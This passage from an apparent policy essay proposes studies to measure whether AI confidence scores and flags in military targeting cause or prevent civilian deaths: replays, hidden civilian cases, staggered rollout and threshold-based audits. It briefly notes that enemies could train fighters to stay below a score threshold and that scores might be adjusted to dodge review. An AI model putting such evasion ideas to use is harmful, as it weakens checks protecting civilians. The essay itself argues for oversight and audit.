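| Record every candidate | N, p, f and c | Scores match outcomes, and flagged cases get effective reviews | High scores are often wrong and get the shortest reviews | Harm changes mainly when commanders change thresholds or casualty limits |

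More than one view could be right. For example, scores might help analysts who have 15 minutes per case but mislead analysts who have only one minute.

The cheapest study would replay old cases. Researchers would give analysts files from past operations, exactly as they stood before the strike, and ask them to approve or reject each target. One group would see the confidence score, another no score, and a third only a label such as "military". This would directly measure c for each way of presenting the same evidence, and researchers could also count how many real targets each group rejected.

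Detecting a rise in c from 55 to 70 per cent would require each group to judge about 160 civilian cases. A group of twenty analysts could do that if each judged eight civilians mixed in with many more real targets. Repeating the study with time limits of three and 15 minutes would show whether the display or the time makes more difference.

The main obstacle is finding cases with a known answer. Researchers would have to choose cases in which ground investigations or independent records had settled the victim's status, and these may be easier to judge than typical ones. The status of buildings is simpler to establish, because a school, for example, leaves years of evidence of its use. Famous cases such as the Kabul and Minab strikes would be useless, since analysts would recognise them. The files contain secret sources, so participants would need security clearance, but the force could publish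 the catch rates without releasing any files. The test raises little ethical objection, although researchers ought to warn analysts that they might approve a strike that killed a family in reality.

**Hiding civilian cases in exercises.** To measure f, the rate at which the software flags civilians, exercise directors could add invented civilians to the data it scores. A replay can't show this rate. Some of the invented civilians should be likely to score high, such as a man carrying his brother's phone or an aid worker who often calls militants. The directors would count how many get a flag, how many flagged civilians the reviewers reject, and how many unflagged ones the reviewers catch anyway.

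Airport security services test their staff in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. The hidden cases have to be rare, or reviewers will start looking for them. If civilians make up 3 per cent of the files, a test with 100 hidden civilians needs more than 3,300 files, which a force could spread over a year of exercises. If the software flagged 60 of the 100, the true value of f would probably lie between 50 and 70 per cent.

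Directors must never put these cases on a live target list, because an invented fighter needs an address, and if the file ended up in an operational database, somebody could bomb whoever lives there. The test also covers only mistakes its designers thought of, so good results would not rule out a failure like the one at Minab.

**Introducing flags in random order.** A field study could show what a force does with the time that flags save, which replays and exercises can't. Armed forces rarely equip every unit on the same day, so they could draw lots for the order. Suppose unit A gets flags in April, B in July, C in October and D the following January. If headquarters loosens the rules on strikes in July, the change affects all four units, and researchers can still compare A and B, which have flags, with C and D, which don't. The before-and-after figures for Somalia don't allow this kind of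 comparison.

Sánchez mentions a trial of this type, called a stepped-wedge trial, in acute stroke care. The design would work less well in war because units fight in different places, some campaigns end within weeks, and officers who move between units take their habits with them. Four units would also be too few for a firm conclusion. Researchers would have to count targets and bystander deaths as well as misidentifications, or they would miss the extra harm from a faster campaign.

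People in the target area can't consent to an experiment, so using a lottery to decide which units get flags first is defensible only if nobody yet knows whether flags help and every unit keeps all its existing checks. The flags would then be an extra safeguard. It would be unethical and illegal for researchers to randomly lower a threshold or remove a verification step to see how many more civilians died. If early results showed a clear benefit, the force would have to give flags to the remaining units at once. It would also have to keep the schedule secret until the study ended, because an enemy who knew which units lacked flags could exploit the difference.

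The most informative study would be observational. A force would record the score, threshold, flag, review time and outcome for every candidate target, including those reviewers rejected, and let independent auditors analyse the records.

Auditors could then use the same method as the economists who studied rounded hamlet scores in Vietnam. Suppose a force flags every candidate scored below 90 for an extra review. Candidates scored 89 and 90 are almost identical, but only those scored 89 get the review. If the force strikes civilians in 11 per cent of the cases scored 90 and 4 per cent of those scored 89, the review probably prevented about 64 per cent of the errors. The comparison would require a little over 200 candidates on each side of the cutoff. Auditors would also have to check for an unusual number of scores at or just above 90, which could mean that someone had adjusted them to avoid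 a review.

The people investigating the deaths should not see the scores, since a 95 beside a man's name could influence their judgement about who he was. The auditors should also fix their definition of a civilian in advance, or report results under both the narrow and the broad definitions of a fighter. Some cases will remain unresolved. If 30 of 300 strikes certainly harmed civilians and the evidence on another 60 is unclear, the share that harmed civilians is between 10 and 30 per cent, and a conclusion that holds only at one end of that range isn't settled.

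Armed forces have good reason to keep some of this secret. An enemy that knew the features and the threshold could train its fighters to keep their scores below it. But auditors with security clearance could examine the full records and publish only the error rates, after a delay. The need for secrecy doesn't justify withholding those rates indefinitely, particularly from legislators.

The United States has been moving away from this kind of record-keeping. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025 and scrapped its database of civilian harm records. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. The centre is developing an AI assistant that might help them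 complete assessments faster, but it can't replace evidence that was never collected.

*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell, 2026) says that members of Congress are trying to regulate military AI but that important gaps in civilian protection remain. Hudson notes that no rule requires a pause or an independent audit after grave civilian harm.

If Palantir's platform logs operations as advertised, the military may still have some of the necessary data, namely scores and review times from the war in Iran. Auditors could draw 300 of the 13,500 strikes at random and, if Iran allowed it, send investigators to find out who died. A sample of that size would be enough to estimate the share of strikes that harmed civilians to within about 4 percentage points.
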